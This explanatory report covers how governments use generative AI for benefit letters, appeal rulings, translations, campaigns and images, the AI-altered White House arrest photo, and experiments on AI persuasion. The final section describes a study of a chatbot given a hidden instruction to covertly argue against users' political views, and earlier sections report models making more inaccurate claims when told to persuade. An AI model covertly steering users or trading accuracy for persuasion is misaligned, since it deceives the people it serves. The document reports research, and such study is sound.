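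The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, combines templates with generated passages. According to its August 2025 record, *Correspondence Drafting Tool*, ordinary rules choose the template, and OpenAI's GPT-4 chooses when the rules can't. The model also puts legal language into plain English, and staff review and approve each letter. Thirty people were testing the tool, and their 230 requests had produced about 19,850 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 65 words per request, so the model was probably writing only a small part of each letter. Errors in this design tend to come from how the parts fit together. A generated sentence may contradict the fixed paragraph below it, or the model may pick the wrong template and produce a well-written letter that doesn't fit the person's case.

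In free drafting, the model writes the whole letter. The Department for Education's tool finds passages in the department's briefing packs and writes a reply from them. It handles general enquiries, not individual cases. The department expects drafting a reply to take one minute instead of 30, an estimate it made before any user testing (*Correspondence Drafter*, December 2025). It hopes the tool will cover 800 enquiries a month. That would save about 390 staff hours a month if checking took no time, but about 250 if each check took ten minutes.

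A free-form draft can be faithful to its sources and still wrong, because the sources may be out of date. One of the briefs in the department's test set dates from October 2022. Free-form benefit notices have another problem, because each one is a new text that no lawyer has seen, and nothing guarantees that it contains the required elements.

Simplifying a notice carries the same risk, even when the original is lawful. Suppose the state sends a notice explaining that it counted an income of $2,900 a month for a household of three, that the limit is $2,500, and that coverage will end on 30 June unless the reader asks for a hearing before then. An official asks a model to make the text shorter and friendlier, and it might produce: "Your coverage is ending because your income is too high. If you disagree, you can appeal." Both sentences match the original and are easy to read. But if the family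 has four members and the limit for four is $3,000, they still qualify, and they can't tell from the new text that the state used the wrong household size. They also don't know that an appeal in July would come too late to keep their coverage going.

A model asked to shorten a letter may well cut figures, dates and references to regulations because they look like clutter. A groundedness test like GOV.UK Chat's would not catch the omissions. In a safer design, the case database supplies the figures and dates, the appeal paragraph stays fixed, and the model rewrites only the explanation around them. A simple program can then check that the finished letter contains each required item, but not that the explanation is right.

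In 2023, New Jersey's labour department used a model to draft a Spanish glossary of unemployment terms, which bilingual call-centre agents checked. Staff have had an AI translation assistant since April 2024, and officials say it makes them three times as fast, according to Slator's *New Jersey shares AI translation tool materials with other states*. An official told Government Technology that the share of applications made in Spanish rose from one in 120 to about one in 44. Some of that rise may have come from the state's redesign of the service at the same time, or from a January 2023 law requiring better language access. The figure covers only applications, so it doesn't show whether people understand the notices they get back.

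Staff may also draft letters with tools their employer never approved. Thomas Elsbury, a British tax adviser, noticed American spellings, odd formatting and generic replies in letters from HMRC, the tax authority, about research tax credits. He asked whether HMRC had used AI, and it refused to confirm or deny this. According to the accountancy firm Crowe, a tribunal overruled the refusal, partly because secrecy could put people off making legitimate claims.

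HMRC then replied that the team had not used generative AI, which was "not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters". But Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of ‘cover-up’ over staff’s unauthorised use of AI* cites advisers who say that individual caseworkers used AI on these claims in 2023. It also cites a source who says HMRC disciplined some staff in its small business compliance directorate for using AI in correspondence. According to Crowe's *HMRC's AI ambitions*, HMRC has since given 28,000 staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and its intended uses include drafting letters.

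### When the draft is also the decision

If an official has already decided a claim, a model that writes the letter only has to explain the decision. If the model also proposes the outcome, the official who signs the letter is accepting that outcome as well as the wording.

When someone in Nevada appeals an unemployment decision, a state referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a new process, which the state planned to start in 2026. Google's model reviews the evidence from the hearing, looks up state law and writes the ruling, which the referee must approve. In tests on old appeals, the model sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents. The agency's director says both faults are fixed.

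Under the contract, the model must make decisions that state workers judge correct at least nine times out of ten. At that minimum, referees would have to find 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. The director notes that these rulings can end up in court.

The time savings are also uncertain. Officials say the model could produce a ruling in five minutes, while a person needs ten minutes to several hours. Reviewing the model's work can add 10 to 30 minutes, so the new process may be slower for a simple appeal. For a complex appeal, it saves hours only if the referee doesn't recheck the whole record, where a wrong ruling would show. A critic quoted in the headline of Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* said the process saves time only "if the review is very cursory".

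### How many errors reviewers catch

Nearly every agency that uses these tools says a person checks the output. How much this helps depends on how many errors the person finds. Suppose an agency sends a million letters a year and 2% of the drafts are materially wrong, meaning the mistake could change what the reader does or receives. If reviewers catch 70% of those 20,000 drafts, 6,000 wrong letters still go out.

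Reviewing a million letters at two minutes each takes about 33,000 hours, or 20 full-time staff for a year. At ten minutes each, it takes 100 staff. An agency that bought the software to save money will be tempted to choose the smaller team. But two minutes is only enough time to read a letter, not to compare it with the file.

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily reduce the number of bad letters an agency sends. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer sees 49 sound drafts for every bad one, and each sound draft is a reason to read the next one less closely. Suppose an agency produces a million drafts at that rate and reviewers catch 70% of the 20,000 bad ones, so 6,000 get through. If a new model halves the error rate but reviewers relax and catch only 40% of the 10,000 bad drafts, 6,000 still get through.

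Psychologists call this tendency automation bias, and they have found it in pilots using cockpit aids and doctors using diagnostic software. Evidence from caseworkers is much weaker. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warned that Nevada's reviewers could trust the model too much, but this was his expert opinion rather than a measurement. To check for over-reliance, the Home Office interviewed people who had used its summaries, and none thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. These interviews are weak evidence because people are bad at noticing their own over-reliance.

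An agency could measure the problem by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray screen. The agency would also need to know how often staff make mistakes when writing letters unaided, which may be more than 2% of the time. The prosecution service introduced its tool partly because copying details into letters by hand could cause errors. However, one bad instruction to a model can put the same mistake in thousands of letters, unlike the scattered errors staff make.

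### Citizens write back with AI

Writing a letter to the state used to take time and some skill, which kept the number of letters down. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) calls this rationing through friction, and argues that language models remove the friction. A caseworker for one Labour MP told The Guardian that about half the office's emails now involve AI: "It started as a trickle in 2024 and now it's an onslaught."

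In May 2026, Britain's information regulator published guidance for public bodies on AI-written freedom of information requests. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies*, some of these requests misquote the law, and the guidance calls some "very long, repetitive".

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for the same pattern abroad. They used a language model to search for affected services in 12 countries and got 2,288 candidates. They kept only those with a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or other reputable source that attributed the change to AI. They checked the cases by hand and ended up with 84 in 11 jurisdictions. In 58 of these, officials themselves attributed the change to AI.

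Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50; both happened in 42. People mostly had a model write the text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. There is no evidence that these claimants win more often.

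Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the increases or that the 84 cases show how common the problem is. Their method collects only positive examples, just 25 cases have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. They do argue that any other explanation would require many separate institutions to make the same mistake independently. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because officials in different countries read the same news about AI, and an agency with a backlog has an incentive to blame something outside its control. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British bodies that investigate complaints. He found a broad upward trend over three years, but apparently none of the bodies had formally analysed AI's role in it.

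*The New Pro Se* (2026) examines 12,451 civil complaints that people filed in US federal courts without a lawyer. Among complaints written as free text, those flagged as AI-written had about 37% more legal citations for their length than unflagged ones from the same period. Complaints on the courts' standard forms showed no such pattern. The extra citations give clerks more to check without making the case better.

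Agencies have a strong incentive to automate in response. If letters double and staffing stays the same, each reply gets half the time, and a drafting tool is quicker to obtain than new caseworkers. In 21 of the 84 cases, governments introduced AI tools specifically because of the surge, mostly for a single step such as detecting fake medical certificates. In 14 cases they made applying harder instead. Fees and compulsory appointments work quickly, but they deter poorer people most. Schmitz and colleagues don't expect services to collapse. They prefer digital identity checks and structured forms, though major redesigns can take years.

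Important facts can also get lost when claimants and agencies both use language models. A claimant's model might expand two paragraphs into twenty pages, and the agency's model might then summarize those pages in two paragraphs that leave out an illness. Agencies could avoid some of this correspondence by sending clearer notices. If a notice shows a mother that the state counted three people in her household of four, she can correct the mistake in one line.

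## Announcements, campaigns, images and video

People can check a benefits letter against the facts of their own lives, but most people who see a press release or a campaign video rely on the government's account, because they weren't at the scene and haven't read the studies.

### From one brief to 120 messages

Suppose a health ministry plans a heatwave campaign. An official writes a brief that covers who is at risk, what they should do, the helpline number and the dates. A language model turns the brief into a press release. The official asks for versions for carers, building workers, parents and landlords, each as a text message, a radio script, a poster, a social media post and a notice for clinics. The model then translates everything into six languages, and an image generator makes the pictures. A policy expert checks the facts, a manager approves the package, and the press office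 publishes it.

A government office that adapts an announcement for four audiences, in five formats and six languages, produces 120 messages. A language model can write them in minutes, but checking them takes 20 hours at ten minutes each, and whoever checks the translations has to read the language. When the office wrote one release and paid for two translations, everyone in the approval chain read the same text. With 120 messages, a busy manager will probably read the originals and trust the translations.

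The work these tools replace also provided checks. A translator would phone to ask what an ambiguous sentence meant, and a photographer had to be at an event to take a picture of it. Tailored messages also weaken outside scrutiny. Journalists and political opponents catch errors in a national announcement because they all read the same words, but if landlords and tenants get different versions, perhaps nobody outside the ministry sees both.

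As with benefit letters, a ministry can lock the details that must not change (here the helpline number, dates and any legal claims) and have software compare them across all versions. Britain's Government Communication Service, the professional body for the state's press and campaign staff, has its own drafting assistant, Assist. The service's policy rules out sending AI-written messages to the public without human oversight. It also forbids staff to use generative AI to alter existing content in a way that replaces its original meaning.

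### Warnings in more than one language

Translating emergency warnings can save lives. During a tornado outbreak in Kentucky in 2021, a Spanish-speaking family ignored a warning in English and took shelter only when the same warning arrived in Spanish, a researcher who interviewed them told the Associated Press. At the time, the US National Weather Service relied mostly on bilingual forecasters, who translated by hand between other duties.

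The agency then worked with Lilt, an AI translation company, and trained its software on weather terms. In 2023 the agency announced that this had cut the time for translating a forecast from an hour to ten minutes, though that figure doesn't measure the quality of the translations. Weather warnings suit the method because the same terms come up every day and translations of phrases like "take shelter now" are easy to check in advance. A campaign slogan with a pun is much harder to translate this way.

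The agency had come to depend on a supplier, Lilt, for this safety service, and the translations stopped for several weeks when the contract lapsed in April 2025.

In December 2023, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke in Hindi to visitors from Tamil Nadu while Bhashini, the government's AI translation platform, translated his speech into Tamil for them. Nobody can approve a live translation before the audience hears it, so officials can only test the system beforehand and correct mistakes later.

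### Studies that nobody wrote

In May 2025 a US presidential commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. The report had more than 500 footnotes. A week later, the news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies did not exist. One was a paper on anxiety in teenagers attributed to Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, who told reporters she hadn't written it.

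The Washington Post then found that some web addresses in the footnotes contained a tag that OpenAI's software leaves in references. This is good evidence that someone used a chatbot on the footnotes, though it doesn't show who wrote the rest. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and did not say whether staff had used AI. The health department replaced the false references and said the substance of the report was unchanged.

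Invented references are a typical hallucination. A model trained on thousands of bibliographies can combine a plausible title with a real journal and a researcher who works on the subject, so the reference looks real unless someone looks it up. Looking up 500 references at two minutes each takes about 17 hours. Software can check whether each paper exists, but someone still has to read the paper to see whether it supports the claim. The report also needed that second check, because some researchers whose studies were real complained that it had misdescribed their findings.

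### Video generators at the Department of Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs US immigration enforcement, published its latest list of AI uses on 28 January 2026, under a budget office memorandum that requires such lists from federal agencies. Law enforcement was the most common use, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, had earlier counted 36 generative AI uses of all kinds at the department in 2024, up from 5 in 2023.

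One entry covers editing images, videos and other public affairs materials. It lists Google's Veo 3 video generator and Adobe Firefly, and gives an estimate of between 100 and 1,000 licences for the department, according to Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*. Staff use Veo through Flow, a Google program that lets one person generate clips with dialogue and background noise and join them into a film.

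By then, immigration agencies had posted many videos that looked AI-generated, including recruitment advertisements. The list was the first firm evidence that the department had AI tools for making public material. However, it doesn't connect any tool to any video, so outsiders still can't tell which posts used the tools.

### The altered arrest photograph

On 22 January 2026 the US government announced the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota. She had taken part in a protest at a church in Saint Paul where a local immigration enforcement official is a pastor. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of agents leading her away, in which she looked composed. About half an hour later, the official White House account on X posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong in tears and text calling her a "far-left agitator". The Intercept's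 *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reconstructed this sequence with image search tools, which found no earlier copy of the crying version.

The post had no disclaimer. *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (PetaPixel, 2026) reports that X users added a note saying the image was "digitally altered", and cites The Guardian's observation that Levy Armstrong's skin looked darker. The next day she released her own video of the arrest (Fortune, 2026). She looks mostly impassive in the photos and video.

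Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, answered the critics on X: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* treats his reply as a tacit admission that staff had changed the picture. The White House did not say how they had changed it.

Prosecutors had charged Levy Armstrong with a federal offence, so the picture's viewers included potential jurors. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that some viewers might read her tears as guilt, and that he would use the post as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby, another defence lawyer, did not expect any judge to dismiss charges over it. The wider case was still open in August 2026, when a judge demanded grand jury records on the journalist Don Lemon and his co-defendants, whom prosecutors had charged over the same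 protest (Tensley and Paul, 2026, *A Federal Judge Is Examining the Justice Department’s Case Against Don Lemon*).

### Before and after January

Many similar pictures came before this one, most of them obvious fantasies. In *The AI president*, Tuquero (2025) counted 36 posts with AI content on President Trump's Truth Social account between his inauguration and October 2025, of which 21 glorified him or his administration and 12 attacked opponents. The White House's X account had made at least 14 such posts, including one of Trump dressed as the pope, which he said somebody else had made "in fun".

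Other governments have tried the style. In October 2025 the official X account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted an image of him beside Trump, who was wearing a Nobel Peace Prize medal although he had not won the prize.

Since January, Trump has posted more pictures that look like ordinary photographs. In September 2026 he shared one of himself welcoming the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* reports that both first ladies were apparently missing, leaving only Natalie Harp, a Trump aide, in the background. Experts cited in gen-ai.news' *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026) concluded that Harp had replaced an official. The accounts differ on who is missing, but in both the picture does not show the real scene.

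In October, Trump posted before-and-after photos of a White House column on Truth Social to show off restoration work. The "after" picture shows a different number of steps on each side of the column, and Google's detection tool labelled it "made or edited with OpenAI", according to gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026). The edit matters because the photo was meant as proof that the work was done. The account is the president's own rather than an institution's, but he uses it to announce policy.

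The White House has also posted memes, as it promised. Days before the midterm elections, it attacked Democrats with an AI-generated image of a pumpkin carved with a racist stereotype, according to Comic Sands' *White House Ripped After Posting Halloween Photo Of Racist Stereotype* (2026).

### Misleading video without AI

The same accounts have misled people with real footage. In late 2025 The Washington Post identified at least six DHS videos from the previous three months that misrepresented where or when they were filmed. Mediaite's *Trump White House Defends Misleading DHS Propaganda Because They Are ‘Banger Memes’* describes an August montage about securing Washington, D.C., that used clips from Los Angeles, West Palm Beach and the sea off Nantucket. Another video presented a scene from Illinois as an attack on a federal building in Portland, with the watermark of the journalist who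 filmed it cropped out.

Lubin reports in *DHS is using old videos of chaos and protest* that the department labelled a clip "New York" when it came from a 2019 operation in the Pacific. The video blamed earlier administrations, but the operation took place during Trump's first term. A White House video about chaos in Chicago included palm trees. The department did not dispute the errors, and its spokeswoman said the videos with errors were a small share of the hundreds it had posted that year.

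All of this could have been done without AI. A rule that covers only AI content would not apply to any of the six videos, and it might not apply to the arrest photograph either if staff altered it with ordinary photo software. Viewers need to know whether a picture shows what its caption claims, and knowing which tool was used only partly answers that. With AI, though, an editor who wants to show a weeping protester no longer has to find footage of one.

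### Why labels disappear

Companies mark AI images in two main ways. Many tools record in the file's metadata which program made or changed the picture. Google's SynthID hides a pattern in the pixels that Google's software can detect but viewers can't see. Either kind of machine-readable mark can fail, and then a citizen may not see a label.

Editing tools may not label images altered with AI. MIT Technology Review (2026) points out that Adobe labels content automatically only if AI made all of it, and otherwise leaves the choice to the user. A real photograph with an AI-generated face would therefore not be labeled automatically.

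Even when an AI tool marks its output, ordinary handling can remove the mark. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata, and that cropping defeated the labels.

A platform may also ignore a mark that survives. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports that Instagram recognised some images made with the AI tool of its owner, Meta, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they don't read the metadata field that Meta uses. *Platform Transparency Falters* summarises a Washington Post test of eight platforms in which only YouTube disclosed that a video was AI-generated, and its notice was hard to find.

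In a March 2026 audit, Indicator posted more than 200 AI images and videos on platforms that had promised to label them. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. The audit did not cover X, where the White House posted the arrest photograph. The rates would probably be lower for a press office trying to avoid labels, since anyone can crop a file or take a screenshot before posting.

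The arrest photograph also showed that the pixel marks can be unreliable. When The Intercept tested the image, SynthID's detector first identified it as altered by Google's AI, but in a later test classified the crying version as authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy. Comparing the image with Noem's post confirmed that it had been altered, which was possible only because she had published the original.

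Laws increasingly make parties other than the toolmaker responsible for disclosing AI content. Since September 2025, China has required platforms to check for AI content and label it. EU rules require anyone who uses AI to create a deepfake to disclose that it is AI-generated.

Ukraine's foreign ministry adopted a simpler safeguard for its own videos. In May 2024 it introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated spokeswoman who reads out consular news. The ministry said from the start that she was artificial and that officials write and check her statements. Each video has a QR code that links to the text on the ministry's website. A forger can copy her face and voice but can't put a false statement on the site without breaking into it, though the safeguard works only for people who scan the code.

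### Is it a joke or a record?

The White House defends its pictures as an accepted style of humour. "Nowhere in the Constitution does it say we can't post banger memes," its account wrote in July 2025. This defence is reasonable for cartoons, since hardly anyone believed that Trump had become pope, and governments have long used caricature in posters. Some of the administration's videos reach more people on social media than mainstream news reports do, according to a Washington Post finding quoted by The UnPopulist.

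The defence is much weaker for the arrest photograph, because some people may not recognise it as a meme. *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praises the White House's social media team. He said that people who live online would recognise a meme at once, while grandparents might not, "but because it looks real", they would ask their family about it. On this account, the post spreads partly because some viewers think it is a real photograph. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, thinks the word "meme" is meant to shield the White House from criticism for posting manipulated media.

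Critics object that people trust official accounts to be factual. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) argued that many would believe the image because it came from a verified account at the highest level of government. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have surveyed the people who saw it. According to Khaleej Times, several users asked under the post why someone had altered the image to make her appear to cry, so at least some viewers were not deceived.

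In an experiment that MIT Technology Review describes, participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime. Some still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even after a warning that it was fake. If the same holds for photographs, a correction won't fully undo the effect of a picture of a weeping suspect. But a confession is stronger evidence of guilt than tears, so the arrest photo may have a smaller effect.

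False pictures can also make people doubt true ones. When US immigration enforcement shared an image of a woman holding a supportive sign in Portland, critics suspected that AI had invented her. DHS provided surveillance video to prove that she existed, but analysts found that someone had erased most of a Spanish curse from the pavement at her feet. John Cohen, a former DHS official, warned that people who stop believing the department will ignore it in an emergency, but no one has yet measured whether they do.

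Officials can also exploit doubt about whether a video is real. In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. A White House official told Time magazine that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump then told reporters that the video was probably AI, and added, "If something happens, it's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI."

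## How far messages written by AI change opinions

Since late 2022, researchers have tested how well language models persuade people in experiments with more than 100,000 participants. In these experiments, one written message typically moves opinions by 2 to 7 points out of 100, and a conversation with a chatbot moves them by about 10. Both effects are probably much smaller outside a paid survey.

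### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know whether a message raises support for a carbon tax. They ask 2,000 people to rate the tax from 0 to 100, then randomly assign each person to read either the message or something irrelevant, such as a short history of skiing. The people who read the irrelevant text are the control group. Everyone then rates the tax again. If the average rises from 50 to 54 among people who read the message and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the message had an effect of 3 points. The control group's 1-point rise comes from other causes, such as people thinking harder the second time.

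Some researchers instead use a scale from 1 to 5, which has four steps, each equal to 25 points out of 100. Others report the effect in standard deviations, which compares it with how much people's answers normally vary. To see whether the effect lasts, researchers survey the same people again some weeks later.

These experiments tend to overstate how much a message would change opinions in ordinary life. Researchers pay the participants, who therefore read to the end. Some participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers.

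### Reading one message

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested messages written by OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. The AI messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points, for a ban on assault weapons by 1.8 points, and for a group of four other policies, including a carbon tax, by 3.2 points. Messages by ordinary people raised support for the smoking and weapons bans by 3.4 and 2.4 points, so neither AI nor human messages were clearly more persuasive. About 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it.

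People in another group read an AI draft that someone had picked as the best of five, which is roughly how a press officer might use a chatbot. Picking the best draft added about 0.9 points on average, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

In the largest of these experiments, British participants changed their opinions more. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) found that a 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and one by GPT-4.5 by 6.9. Newer models may write better messages, but the topics probably matter too. Most Americans already have an opinion about assault weapons, the topic on which Bai and colleagues found the smallest effect. The British study covered a much wider range of issues, and few people have a settled view on all of them.

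### Talking with a chatbot

Hackenburg and colleagues mainly studied conversations. They recruited 76,977 British adults and had them talk to one of 19 models, which was instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns without losing their pay, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average.

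A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, and one with GPT-4.5 by about 10.5, roughly 50% more than the written messages did. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Chatbots may be no more persuasive than a good video. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared a chat about university fees for undocumented immigrants with a three-minute video in which a teacher talks about students he has taught. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chat shifted opinions by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, both effects had fallen to about 0.2. In a second experiment, a newer model was no more persuasive than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. Models do seem to persuade better than people in written conversation, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based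 dialogue* (2026) reports that they beat even skilled persuaders.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots can change how people feel about candidates in a *Nature* study published in December 2025. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* describes how they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The chatbots slightly strengthened the views of people who already favoured the chatbot's candidate, and had a stronger effect on people who opposed that candidate. Experiments in Canada and Poland gave similar results.

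Unlike conversations, written messages may persuade supporters of a policy more than opponents. From their experiments with AI messages, Bai and colleagues estimated that someone whose support started at 80 out of 100 moved about 3 points further than someone who started at 20. One possible reason is that a chatbot can respond to an opponent's objections, while the writer of a leaflet has to guess them. That would make leaflets better at encouraging people who already favour vaccination and conversations better at reaching sceptics, though no experiment here compared the two on vaccines.

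### The most persuasive answers contain more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight instructions for making models persuasive. Telling the models simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Telling them to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, more than any other instruction, including those to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Across the eight instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

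When instructed to supply facts, GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A model with web search rated the claims' accuracy, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

The researchers also estimated that combining the most effective model, instruction and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. Each conversation would contain about 22 checkable claims, of which about seven (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation in the study.

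The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and the *Nature* studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that produces 25 claims in nine minutes probably runs out of strong evidence and turns to weaker material.

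In principle, then, a government could persuade people with accurate facts alone. Limiting a chatbot to official documents, as GOV.UK Chat does, should prevent many errors, but it would also give the model fewer facts to use, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that design. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", in an article accompanying the study by Lin and colleagues (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025). Uneven errors are a particular problem for a public body that must treat both sides of a referendum fairly.

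The more persuasive format is also the harder one to check, since no official reads a chatbot's reply before the citizen does.

### Whether personal data helps

Governments know a lot about the people they write to. A tax authority, for example, knows their income, employer and often their children's ages. If models could use such data to write more persuasive messages, governments would have an unusual advantage, so the dispute over tailoring matters more for them than for most senders.

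Early studies disagreed about whether tailoring messages to the reader makes them more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) found little gain from tailoring written political messages. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found that adverts matched to people's personalities worked better than other adverts. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that ChatGPT's personalised messages could influence attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

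The best-known evidence for tailoring messages to the reader comes from debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against an assigned opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Before and after the ten-minute debate, people rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5.

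GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without the data, it had no clear advantage over humans. The data did not make human opponents measurably more persuasive. The article concluded that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it.

That conclusion rested on a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* (September 2026) that the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data was not statistically significant. Their best estimate is still that the data raised the odds of agreement by 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. The finding that personalised GPT-4 beat human debaters stands.

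The corrected result no longer conflicts with the larger study. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising conversations, including training a model on data about the participants. Together they added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. Salvi and colleagues could not have detected a gain that small, because only 150 people debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data and 150 when it did not. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliably detecting a gain of 0.43 would take roughly 34,000 people in each group.

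Other differences between the studies may explain part of the disagreement. A model in a conversation already adapts to the other person by replying to what they write, so knowing their age adds little. Personality may also be more useful than age or party, although Hackenburg and colleagues' data included people's own explanations of their views, which should reveal more than either. The simplest explanation is that people respond similarly to the same good argument, so choosing a different one for each person gains little.

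A gain of half a point is a weak reason for a ministry to send every household a different argument, because doing so makes it much harder for outsiders to scrutinise the messages. Ministries have better reasons to write separate heatwave notices for carers and building workers, who need different instructions, but these experiments did not measure how useful such notices are.

### Health campaigns

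Research on public health messages comes closest to official communication, because governments routinely ask people to get vaccinated or stop smoking. But researchers in this area often ask people how persuasive a message is, which is a weaker measure than whether it changed their opinion. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, people rated the persuasiveness of messages about the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that can cause cancer. They rated GPT's messages higher on subjects such as side effects, stigma and what other people do, and human-written messages higher on practical matters such as how convenient it is to get vaccinated.

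These ratings do not show that anybody's view of the vaccine changed. Chen and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a message's persuasiveness rarely match how much it changes their opinions. The result on convenience may still be useful to a health ministry. Practical messages depend on details such as which clinic is open on Saturday, and a model has those details only if somebody supplies them.

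*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis, or pooled analysis, of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. The analysis found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes, but AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. Changes in opinion also don't reliably predict action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign a petition.

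None of the large experiments by Bai, Salvi, Hackenburg, Chen and their colleagues tested messages from a government. This is a serious gap, because a government's name on a message could make it more or less persuasive. Trust in an official name, which some early GOV.UK Chat users showed, could make a health message more convincing. People who distrust the government might reject the same message on sight, and they are often the people a vaccination campaign most needs to reach.

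### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Researchers pay people in survey experiments to talk about politics, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and recruited several thousand to use a chatbot they had built, which could search the web, write code and remember earlier conversations. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for another eight weeks.

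One group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted. A second group used the normal chatbot. A third also used the normal chatbot, then had one final conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds on the subject.

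Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 point out of 100, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 12 points. In a hypothetical referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would change the vote by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would change it by 21 points.

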